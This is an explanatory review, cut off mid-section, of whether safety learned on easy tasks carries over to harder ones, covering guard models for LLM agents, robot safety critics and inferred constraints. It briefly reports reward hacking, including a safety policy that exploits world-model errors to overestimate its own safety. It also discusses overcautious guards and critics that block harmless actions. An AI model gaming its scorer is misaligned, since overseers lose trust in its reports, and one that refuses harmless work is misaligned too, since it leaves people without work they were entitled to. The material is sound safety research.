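# Does safety learned on easy tasks carry over to harder ones?

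## What is being carried over, and what makes a task harder

Developers usually teach an AI system to behave safely in settings where mistakes do little harm and people can check the results, such as simulators, short chats and problems with known answers. They then use the system, or part of it, on tasks that take longer, where mistakes do more harm and checking is slow or impossible. Researchers have tested whether safe behavior carries over to such tasks in robots, simulated aircraft and language models.

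Guard models are a simple case. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the term for a separate model that runs beside a main language model and judges its inputs or outputs without changing the main model. Well-known guards such as Meta's Llama Guard classify a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Their makers trained them mainly on chat. But language models now also do agentic tasks, acting over many steps with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service, and operators want guards for those tasks too.

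*AgentDoG* (2026) tested existing guards on 500 logs of agents at work, half of which contained at least one unsafe step. Llama Guard 3 flagged 17 of the 250 unsafe logs (6.8%) and raised no false alarms. In another log from the paper, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact search returns three people with that name, and the agent guesses that the user means the coworker and sends the money. To catch this error, a guard has to notice that the agent acted on a guess. A guard that has learned to spot harmful text has little to detect, because nothing in the log is violent or abusive.

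A system that has learned to be safe on easy tasks may lose some of that safety on harder ones. How much it loses, and whether anyone would notice, depend on what people reuse and on what makes the new task harder.

### What people reuse

Sometimes a safety behaviour is carried over. This is a habit the system learned in training, such as refusing harmful requests, asking before acting, telling the truth or staying within its permissions. The developer gives the trained system a new job and relies on the habit to persist. For example, a developer might give tools to a chat model that has learned to refuse harmful requests, and rely on it to keep refusing them when it can use those tools.

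What is carried over may also be a separate learned model that scores actions or answers. A safety critic estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trained one for simulated robots in a setting that tolerated failures, then used it to rule out risky actions while the robots learned new tasks. A reward model scores outputs, and developers use it to pick the best of several answers or to train a better model. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer. Guards are similar but give a verdict instead of a score, and developers can use them for training too. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) used its guard to filter the examples for training a new agent and as a source of reward. When a scorer is used in training, its mistakes can end up in the agent's behaviour. Training may also lead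 to reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

A constraint model is a learned rule that marks states or actions as forbidden, whatever the task. Given a new goal, a planner looks for the best route that avoids them. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, describe the simplest version, a fixed set of forbidden states. For their simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, these are cubes of airspace. The researchers specify this set themselves, but a constraint model has to infer it from examples and may infer something that was true only of the old task. If a vase always stood on the left of the table during training, the model might forbid the left side of every table.

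### How the systems learn, and how people test them

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In imitation learning, the system copies the recorded actions of a teacher, either a person or another program. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. *AgentDoG* made its own guards by fine-tuning general language models on logs of agents.

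A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. *AgentDoG* gives this as a likely reason for the chat guards' poor results, as they were trained on single prompts and short dialogues but few long logs full of tool calls.

Developers test whether a system has learned something general on held-out examples, which they kept out of training. How much this test shows depends on how far those examples differ from the training data. For the 500 logs, the researchers drew on a library of 2,292 tools that were absent from their training data, but they generated the logs by the same procedure. Their best guard judged 92.8% of the logs correctly. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, four months later, the same guard scored 64.0% on a benchmark of the same name. The general model GPT-5.2 also scored lower, dropping from 90.0% to 69.0%, so the test itself had probably become harder,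 but the specialist guard's score fell further.

### Ways a task can be harder

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, list four things that change when a language model becomes an agent: what it takes in, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information along the way. Taking robots and problem-solving into account as well, a task can be harder in at least these ways:

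- It takes more steps, so there are more chances to go wrong.
- It needs more difficult reasoning. A grader trained on school algebra may have to judge an olympiad proof. Good performance on hard tasks after training or supervision on easy ones only is called easy-to-hard generalization.
- It comes with new tools or powers. A model that could only describe a bank transfer can now make one.
- The dynamics are new, meaning that the same action has a different effect, as when a walking robot steps from carpet onto ice.
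- The stakes are higher. The chance of failure may be exactly what it was before, but a fall now breaks a real robot. An error rate that was tolerable in practice no longer is.
- People cannot check the answer. They then have no reliable way to correct the system in training, and no direct way to measure how often it fails.

These kinds of difficulty usually occur together. Llama Guard 3 caught 46.4% of the unsafe logs in R-Judge, an older collection, compared with the 6.8% reported above for the newer logs. But the R-Judge logs average about five turns and use 114 tools in all, while the newer ones average nine turns and use 1,575. The collections also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the two figures whether length or tools caused the drop. *AgentDoG* also has its own measure of difficulty, which counts a log as hard if four models from different families did not all agree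 on whether it was safe. By that measure, 227 of the 500 logs were hard. This measures how hard a log is to judge, which need not correlate with its length or how much harm the agent could do.

Moving to a new subject area is a distribution shift, but it does not necessarily make the task harder, and several experiments test only the shift. Slutzky and colleagues send their drone to target positions it did not visit in training, and there is no general reason those should be harder to reach. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) changed the names, documents and tool wording in a task but not its underlying workings. Safety training still reduced profitable rule-breaking, and the model went on doing useful permitted work. That is a success, but it is little evidence about longer tasks or more dangerous tools. A failure on a task that is merely new is more informative, because it gives little reason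 to expect better when the task is also harder.

Even the format can matter a great deal. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) started with a small chat guard that scored between 66 and 86 on standard chat tests but 9.8 on agent logs. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a guard catches most unsafe cases and most of its alarms are right. The researchers rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a conversation and an agent log, and fine-tuned the guard on all of them. Its score on agent logs rose to 66.4, and its chat scores barely changed. Much of the original gap seems to have come from the unfamiliar format, but it is hard to say how much because the new training logs also contained kinds of agent failure that are rare in chat data.

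### A bound on how much can go wrong

There is a standard mathematical result about this kind of transfer. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule that sorts examples into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Someone trains it on one group's email and uses it for a new person. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, they prove that

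E(new) ≤ E(old) + ½D + λ

E(old) and E(new) are the rule's error rates on the old and new tasks. For a guard, E(old) would be measured on chat and E(new) on agent logs.

D is a distance between the two sets of tasks. For any two rules the learner could have ended up with, there is a gap between how often they disagree on the old tasks and how often they disagree on the new ones. D is twice the largest such gap. It is large when two rules look alike in training but often disagree in use.

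λ (lambda) is the error of the best single rule for both, adding its error rate on the old tasks to its error rate on the new ones. In the spam case it is small if people broadly agree on what spam is.

The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule, h\*. On the new tasks, the trained rule's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½D higher than on the old tasks. On the old tasks, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

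If a guard errs on 2% of chats, ½D is 10% and λ is 3%, then the guard errs on at most 15% of agent logs. But ½D can be as large as 100%, and then the bound places no limit on the error rate. Because the bound gives only a maximum, a large D does not prove that the guard will fail.

If λ is large, no single rule does well on both sets of tasks, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the old tasks alone cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the new ones. In safety, this could happen if the same command were harmless in a simulator but disastrous on a live server, and the model couldn't tell from the input where the command would run. For the guards, the *UniGuard* result is mildly encouraging, because one small model learned to handle both chat and agent logs, though it handled agent logs only moderately well. A more flexible learner has more rules to choose from, which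 usually makes λ smaller but can also make D larger.

Researchers can estimate D from unlabeled examples, roughly by training a classifier to tell old examples from new ones and measuring its accuracy. Estimating λ requires correct answers for the new tasks. When people cannot check those answers, they have to assume that λ is small.

The theorem also assumes that the rule's decisions don't affect which examples it receives. This assumption fits a guard reading finished logs but fits an agent poorly, because one bad action can lead to situations that training never covered.

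### What length alone does

The bound concerns single judgements. Suppose a guard is right 99% of the time per step and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting through n steps without an error is 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 steps and about 13% for 200, even though no step is harder. To get back to 90% over 200 steps, the guard would have to be right about 99.95% of the time per step.

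Real errors are rarely independent. If the guard misjudges one particular tool every time, its errors are concentrated in the runs that use that tool, and more than 13% of runs finish without an error. For agents, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that language models make mistakes more often once their earlier responses contain some. If an agent's error rate is 1% until its first error, its chance of an error-free run is still 13%, but the runs with errors contain more of them on average than they would if errors were independent.

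### Quiet failure, visible failure and overcaution

A quiet failure is a loss of safety that the checks in use do not show. Llama Guard 3 on the agent logs is a clear example. Every alarm it raised was correct, but it missed 233 of 250 unsafe logs, so an operator who reviewed only the alarms would have seen no mistakes. A guard's own confidence may not reveal the failure either. The small guard that Pham and colleagues started from gave probabilities that matched its real accuracy to within 10 percentage points on chat tests, but they were off by 49 points on average on agent logs. Sending only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer would probably have missed many of its errors.

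Visible failures are easier to deal with because regulators can find out about them and act. On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway, according to the Associated Press in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later the state restricted the company's permit, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

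Overcaution is the opposite error, in which a system blocks or refuses what is harmless. In the *AgentDoG* test, a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99.2% of the unsafe logs, but only because it flagged nearly all 500 logs. Its accuracy was 49.6%, close to the 53.3% of Llama Guard 3, which flagged almost nothing. An operator could not tell from accuracy alone which of the two problems they had. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found both problems among existing guards for agents, and their own guard was clearly overcautious after its first round of training. They reduced the imbalance in further training by giving more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately.

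Overcaution can also look like safety, because a system that does very little breaks few rules. One way to tell them apart is to expand the system's permissions and see whether it uses them. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, the safety-trained model used its expanded permissions and completed nearly as much real work as a model trained only on the task.

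## A safety critic trained on easier robot tasks

In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a safety critic trained on an easier task could protect a robot while it learned a harder one. They called their method safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). They measured safety by counting failures, such as the robot falling over or dropping what it was holding. These are clearly failures, so they are easy to count even as the task gets harder.

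The critic learns mostly from failures that do little or no damage, such as those in a simulator or while the robot moves slowly, so nobody has to specify in advance which movements are dangerous. It needs only a signal, I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure, such as the robot lying on the ground, and 0 otherwise.

### How the critic scores and blocks actions

A robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. When the policy proposes an action a in state s, the critic estimates

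Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × E[γ I(s₁) + γ² I(s₂) + γ³ I(s₃) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states one, two and three steps later. E averages over what could happen if the robot took action a and then followed its policy. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant failures count for less. An attempt ends at its first failure, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. If γ were 1, Q would be the probability of ever failing.

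The critic learns these scores one step at a time. Training moves the score of each action towards γ times the score of the next one, or towards 1 if the robot has failed. Over many repetitions, high scores spread backwards from the fall to the stumble before it, and then to the bad step that caused the stumble.

The critic blocks every action that scores above a threshold ε. The filtered policy gives those actions probability zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1.

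In pre-training, the robot practises the easier task and the critic learns from the robot's failures. Srinivasan and colleagues used a learning method that rewards variety in the robot's actions, because the critic needs examples of many kinds of failure. But if the critic learned from every early attempt, it would score even safe actions as dangerous, because unsafe ones so often followed them. They therefore trained it on recent runs of the filtered policy, and favoured actions just below the threshold, where the critic's accuracy matters most.

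In fine-tuning, the robot starts from the pre-trained policy and learns the harder task. The critic filters every action, and training also penalizes the policy for proposing risky ones. If none of the sampled actions passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest risk score, so it can still take actions that exceed the threshold. In the experiments, these last-resort actions usually steadied the robot but kept it from making much more progress in that attempt.

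### Three tests in simulation

In the first test, an agent on a flat map had to reach a goal. A narrow bridge led straight there between two lava pits, and a longer route went around them. Random noise in the agent's movements made the bridge risky. Every method learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL kept falls rare while learning, at about 1%.

The second test used a small four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and now had to reach 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning. A robot prepared the same way but without the critic fell about three times as often, and it learned less steadily because falls cut its attempts short.

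In the third task, a five-fingered hand had learned to give a cube a quarter turn and now had to turn it an eighth of a turn further. SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but the learner without a critic learned to do the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe their policy as overly cautious on this task. Some of its safety may have come from attempting less, but we can't tell how much from the number of drops alone.

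These results are encouraging, but the increases in difficulty were modest, and the robot and the kind of failure stayed the same. A fall rate of 5% would also still be expensive on a real robot. The researchers report that the method still worked when they changed the dynamics, first by raising the friction of the robot's feet by 25% and, in a separate test, by randomly varying its friction and body masses.

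Srinivasan and colleagues also tested whether the threshold ε controls how much risk the agent takes. With ε at 0.05, the agent went around the lava pits, and with ε at 0.2, it crossed the bridge. An operator can therefore choose a level of risk, but has to do so during pre-training. They set both the threshold and the discount at that stage, using values that suited the easier task, because trying out different values on the harder task would itself be unsafe.

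### What the safety guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε for every policy the robot tries during fine-tuning. The proof, though not the experiments, rests on four assumptions:

1. After pre-training, the critic gives the true score for every state and action it has experienced.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a failed state does so with a probability above ε.
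3. The pre-training data cover every state and action that the robot meets in fine-tuning.
4. From every safe state, at least one action can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption rules out the possibility of rare disasters. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking the robot, an accurate critic scores it at about 0.001 and allows it. The fourth assumption fails when a robot has tipped too far to recover but has not yet hit the ground, because the signal still marks it as safe.

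A harder task is most likely to break the third. To run at 0.4 metres per second, a robot may have to swing its legs and shift its weight in ways it did not need at 0.3. The critic still scores these movements, because a neural network produces an output for any input, but no experience supports the score. A score that is too high makes the robot overcautious, while one that is too low goes unnoticed until the robot falls, because it looks just like a well-founded low score.

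Full coverage would not be enough if the dynamics changed, because the equation averages over outcomes under the pre-training dynamics. A step that was safe on a normal floor may trip a robot whose feet now grip harder, even if the critic was trained on that step many times.

### How far ahead the critic looks

Because of the discount, even a perfectly accurate critic can allow an action that leads to certain failure. Suppose the discount γ is 0.7 and the threshold ε is 0.2. If the failure is four steps ahead, the action scores 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, and the critic blocks it. If the failure is five steps ahead, the action scores about 0.17 and the critic allows it. The range is shorter when failure is uncertain, since a 50% chance of failing three steps ahead also scores about 0.17.

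The critic checks again at the next step, when the failure is four steps away and scores 0.24. That is soon enough if the robot can still escape. If it can't, every action scores too high, and the robot takes the one with the lowest score. This may happen more often on harder tasks, because a faster robot has more momentum and may need to start recovering earlier. With the paper's default settings, a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, the critic blocks an action that is certain to lead to failure within six steps, while an attempt at running lasted up to 500 steps.

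A higher discount would extend the range, but long-range predictions are harder to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) studies this trade-off with a critic that estimates whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps. The researchers trained the critic on flat ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground. Looking further ahead helped it catch failures that took several steps to develop. But at 50 steps it tended to be overcautious in the new conditions, and the robot did worse. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second.

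### Pessimistic critics and recovery policies

One way to deal with unfounded low scores is to train the critic to overestimate the chance of failure, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) did in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. Training raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions already in the robot's records, so an untried action tends to get a higher risk score than a familiar one. In simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

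Using the critic slows learning, and a stricter safety limit slows it further. Even with the limit set to zero, some failures remained because the critic was still inaccurate early in training. The robots learned each task directly, without an easier version first. For tasks too difficult for this approach, Bharadhwaj and colleagues suggest starting with simple tasks where safety is easier to achieve and working up to harder ones.

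SQRL's last resort is also weak, as it picks the least risky of a few actions from a policy trained mainly to complete the task. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) adds a second policy that chooses actions only to lower the critic's score. This policy takes over when the critic flags a proposed action and hands back control once the danger has passed. The paper compares this approach with SQRL and four other methods, using the same pre-trained critic for every method that needs one. In simulation, the recovery method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a physical surgical robot, where the paper compares fewer methods, it achieved three times as many.

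This method needs a second policy for recovery and recorded examples of violations. For a task of lifting one block without toppling others, the researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping pre-training on these records hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterwards, so most of the benefit came from pre-training. But the records came from the same surroundings as the task, so this is weak evidence about harder tasks.

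In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. So the critic had usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy had failed to get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic's warning to call a human supervisor where recovery is hard to learn.

### More varied training

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of situations that are unfamiliar to the critic. *MESA* (2021) trains a critic across several environments so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, then adjusts it with data recorded there. This can correct the critic when the environment's dynamics change, but someone has to collect the data first.

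In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one critic on four simulated two-armed robots and used it on a fifth with a different body. The critic reduced the fifth robot's collisions without further training, and training on four bodies worked better than training on one. The critic in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes its safety rule as a sentence. It worked on some rules that were not in its training data, but got worse as they differed more from the training rules.

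Reuse can also speed up learning. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a simulated agent reused what it had learned about safety on a button-pressing task to learn a goal-reaching task. It needed less experience and met the safety limits sooner, even when the researchers left the reused part unchanged. The second task is not obviously harder than the first, so the result is stronger evidence that safety learning carries over to new tasks than that it carries over to harder ones.

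### Detecting unfamiliar states

Srinivasan and colleagues suggested future work on unfamiliar inputs to the critic. Shithil and Liu (2026) have since measured the problem in *SEVI*. They trained an SQRL-style critic on three robot-arm tasks: pulling the middle block out of a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg in simulation, and plugging in a USB connector with a real arm. They then changed the appearance or layout of the scene, for example by adding distracting objects and moving cables around the USB slot.

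The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs a critic flags and the share of safe runs it passes. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Task | SQRL-style critic, familiar scene | SQRL-style critic, changed scene | SEVI, familiar scene | SEVI, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Nut | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| USB | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

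The SQRL-style critic lost much of its accuracy on the block and USB tasks, although the changes did not clearly make either task harder. On the nut task, its accuracy was close to chance from the start.

SEVI's critic estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate. A recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or there is little evidence. Without the evidence signal, SEVI was about as inaccurate in the changed scenes as the SQRL-style critic. The full version of SEVI had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events during training than an SQRL-style critic that used the same recovery policy. On the real USB task, unsafe events fell from an average of 35 per training session to 15, and the final success rate rose from 68% to 83%.

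In the changed USB scene, most of SEVI's improvement came from fewer false alarms. It passed 91% of safe runs, against 65% for the older critic, but flagged only slightly more of the unsafe runs (57% against 51%). For each task it also needed 150 to 200 human demonstrations of recovery, plus 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set its thresholds. Collecting 50 failures is a serious obstacle if the critic is being reused because failures have become more damaging. Early in training, the robot could also switch repeatedly between its two policies, and Shithil and Liu give no guarantee against violations.

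*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies robots that plan from camera images. Such a robot can use a world model, which compresses each image into a short code, called a latent state, and predicts how the code will change after an action. A safety filter, here a critic with a fallback policy, then evaluates the predicted future. In one example, the world model was trained without examples of a car entering a certain danger zone. It predicted that a car entering the zone would jump to a safe place, so a filter relying on that prediction would have classified the route as safe.

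UNISafe trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree. If they disagree by more than a set threshold, the filter treats the prediction as a failure and steers the robot away from it. In 1,000 simulated attempts at the block task, the robot failed 41% of the time with no filter, 30% with an ordinary filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode about 38% of actions, against 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, against 1%. A version that did not separate uncertainty due to limited data from ordinary randomness failed only 18% of the time, but it left 28% of attempts unfinished and so completed the task safely less often than the robot did with no filter.

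Seo and colleagues set their threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to limit the rate of a chosen error, in this case labeling familiar situations as unfamiliar. It does not guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of unfamiliar situations, and the world model can be wrong in familiar ones too.

The detector is also useful in training. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) explains that a safety policy that learns inside a world model can exploit the model's errors and overestimate its own safety, much as in reward hacking. To discourage this, the paper adopts UNISafe's penalty for uncertain predictions.

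Researchers disagree about what a filter should do when its predictions are uncertain. SEVI and UNISafe intervene. Ju and colleagues also train several critics, whose disagreement rises in unfamiliar states, and they give more weight to the most pessimistic ones, which makes their filter intervene sooner. But the filter makes smaller corrections when the critics disagree more, other things being equal, because the direction of the correction is less reliable. This means it corrects more gently in unfamiliar states, but their robot still stayed upright more often than one without a filter, so the approach can work.

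Detecting unfamiliar states does not help if the critic's input does not show the danger. A hot pan and a cold one look the same through a kitchen robot's ordinary camera, so they may get the same latent state. The filter then has to make the same decision about both, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found in experiments that missing information of this kind can lead to unsafe policies. If the robot trained with cold pans, a hot one would look familiar, and a detector of unfamiliar states would probably not flag it.

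## Constraints learned from demonstrations and reused elsewhere

SQRL's critic had to learn from falls and dropped cubes. Another approach is to watch an expert who avoids such failures and work out what the expert was avoiding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) as using records of experts' behavior to infer the implicit constraints they follow. The learner usually knows the task's reward too, so if the expert passes up reward that was easy to get, a constraint is probably the reason. The result is a constraint model.

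### Inferring a rule from a detour

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An agent starts at the bottom left of a grid two cells wide and five cells tall and earns 10 points for reaching the top left. Going straight up takes four moves, but the expert takes six, crossing to the right column to get around the middle cell of the left column and then crossing back. Each move after the first multiplies the reward's value by 0.7, so the direct route is worth 3.4 points and the detour only 1.7. Since the expert chooses the less valuable route, the middle cell is probably forbidden.

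Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an objective: choose the set C of forbidden states that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that the expert takes better routes more often, but not always:

P(route) = exp(β × value of the route) / Z(C)

A route that enters C has probability zero. β measures how reliably the expert picks the best route. Dividing by Z(C), the sum of exp(β × value) over all permitted routes, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a cell removes the routes through it from this sum, which makes the remaining routes more probable. But if C rules out a route the expert took, the demonstrations have probability zero.

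If the grid had only the two routes above and β were 1, an unconstrained expert would take the detour about 15% of the time. The probability of five detours in a row would be below 0.01%, compared with 100% if the middle cell were forbidden.

The objective also favors forbidding harmless cells. If the expert always crosses back in the top row, forbidding the cell just below the goal removes other detours that the expert happened not to use, which makes the demonstrations even more probable. Scobee and Sastry therefore look for the fewest constraints that explain the behavior well.

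Their method needs a list of separate states and known dynamics. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a neural network that scores each state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed), so that the method could work for robots. A simulated agent first learns to maximize reward under the current scores. Training then lowers the scores of state-action pairs that appear in this agent's behavior but not the expert's, and the cycle repeats. A penalty for low scores helps prevent unnecessary restrictions.

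### Reusing a constraint on another robot

A robot that copies the expert's policy learns the rule and the task together. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) note in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it then needs new demonstrations to learn a new task. A constraint doesn't specify a goal, so a planner can combine it with any goal. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to avoid the scene of an accident whatever its destination.

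Anwar and colleagues tested this with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for moving away from the center of its map. Ant moves backwards more easily than forwards, so they forbade the region behind the line x = −3. They learned the constraint from an expert Ant, then gave it to two new agents, an Ant with two legs disabled and a much simpler robot called Point. Point earns reward for circling the center at a distance of 10 units, a path that crosses the forbidden region.

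Both new agents performed as well as an expert, on average over five runs. The researchers also tried two other ways of learning the constraint, one of which, adapted from a well-known imitation method, had done as well as ICRL on the original Ant. After the transfer, agents using either alternative never entered the forbidden region, but they earned less reward than an agent that ignored the constraint and whose run ended early when it violated it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these constraints forbade too much, a problem that the original test had not revealed for the imitation method.

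The transfer to Point also needed some human help. Most of the constraint model's inputs described Ant's body, so the researchers retrained it on position alone. This worked because they knew the rule was about position. They could also count violations because they had written the rule themselves. Someone who uses ICRL because nobody can write the rule down can't count violations this way.

### Failures that have not happened yet

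A rule about a place is an easy case, because the place is the same for every robot. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that ICRL usually learns a backward reachable tube instead. For an expert driving through a forest, the failure set contains the states where the car has hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains the states where the car has not hit a tree yet but can no longer avoid hitting one.

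We cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the constraint is to avoid the trees or to avoid the whole tube. Every path from inside the tube ends in a crash, so a driver who never hits a tree must never enter it. Staying out of the tube also guarantees never hitting a tree, because the tube contains the failure set. The best safe policies are therefore the same under either constraint.

Qadri and colleagues then prove that an idealized learner recovers the whole tube. It compares how often an unconstrained agent and the expert visit each state:

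c(s) = log(agent's visits to s / expert's visits to s)

The unconstrained agent explores enough to visit every state at least occasionally. The expert never enters the tube, so c is infinite there. Everywhere else, c is finite if the demonstrations cover every state from which the expert could still avoid failure.

Qadri and colleagues tested this in simulation with two cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. With the obstacle straight ahead, the agile car could back away at a speed of 0.9 and the other at only 0.1, while disturbances pushed either car at up to 0.6 in each direction. They trained a constraint model for each car on demonstrations of about 200 trips and compared it with the tube they had calculated. The two matched approximately, with errors where demonstrations were sparse. The less agile car's forbidden region was clearly larger, although the obstacle was the same.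 The agile car's tube was almost identical to the obstacle. They note that earlier work often used agile systems, which made it look as if ICRL recovered the true constraint.

### A braking example

Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. An expert driving this car at that speed never gets closer than 10 metres to a wall, so ICRL learns a margin of 10 metres.

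Now suppose someone installs the constraint model in a heavier car whose brakes slow it by only 2 metres per second every second. This car needs 25 metres to stop. If it brakes only when it reaches the 10-metre margin, it hits the wall at about 7.7 metres per second, over three-quarters of its original speed. Normal driving would not reveal the problem until the car first had to stop for a wall.

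But the outcome depends on how the car uses the constraint. The first car's margin shrinks as it slows, to 2.5 metres at 5 metres per second and to zero at a standstill. A planner with a model of the heavier car's brakes can calculate that if the car started braking 24 metres from the wall, it would break the rule just before reaching the wall, however hard it braked. The planner therefore starts braking at 25 metres, and the car stops in time. Qadri and colleagues analyze this second use, in which the new robot's policy is optimized for its own dynamics. They conclude that if any policy can satisfy the constraint, the optimized policy will be safe but may be overcautious. For example, the first car would slow down 15 metres too early if it used the heavier car's margin.

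Both the planner and the learner need an accurate model of the new dynamics. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that differences between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements.

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two cars, this would still leave a 10-metre margin. Finding the wall itself would require demonstrations from a vehicle that can stop almost instantly. Qadri and colleagues have not tested the idea. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a related result for rewards, that a learned reward can transfer to any dynamics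 if it comes from at least two experts whose dynamics differ enough. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics.

### Learning from many tasks

Using demonstrations from more tasks addresses a different problem, which is that a constraint model tends to forbid whatever the expert did not do. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. An expert who only makes sandwiches may never go near the sink, so the model might forbid the sink. Adding demonstrations of dishwashing shows that the sink is allowed.

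Their method is a game between one agent for each task and a learner that chooses a single constraint for all of them. The agents maximize their rewards under the current constraint. The learner then picks the constraint that penalizes the agents most compared with the experts, in total over all tasks:

maximize over c: Σₖ [J(agent k, c) − J(expert k, c)]

J is the total penalty under constraint c. Forbidding the sink now also penalizes the dishwashing expert, which makes that choice less attractive.

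The main test used an Ant in a maze with 10 tasks, each with its own combination of start and goal. The Ant could walk through the walls but received a penalty for each step inside one. A constraint model trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training 10 separate models and combining their outputs also failed. With the data from all 10 tasks together, the method recovered most of the maze, and the agents matched the experts' performance and safety.

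The experts had demonstrated these same 10 tasks, so the experiment does not test new ones. Kim and colleagues prove that a constraint learned from enough tasks is, on average, nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks from the same distribution, but harder tasks usually come from a different one. The number of tasks needed for a given total error also grows with the square of the tasks' length. Identifying the constraint exactly, so that it holds for any task, takes as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action. Even for the ten-cell grid with four moves, that is 40 experts.

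*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) takes a more cautious approach, treating everything outside the demonstrations and mixtures of them as unsafe. It does not need to know the experts' rewards. The paper reports safe behavior and strong performance in new tasks and environments. Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted this way cannot really generalize and might do very badly on a new task. That seems a serious problem for harder tasks, which may require behavior that no expert has shown.

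Kim and colleagues assume that the dynamics are the same in every task. Qadri and colleagues applied Kim's multi-task method to their two cars, and it still learned the tube. Adding tasks can remove false constraints, but the learned constraint still includes the braking margin.

### Constraints and corrected rewards

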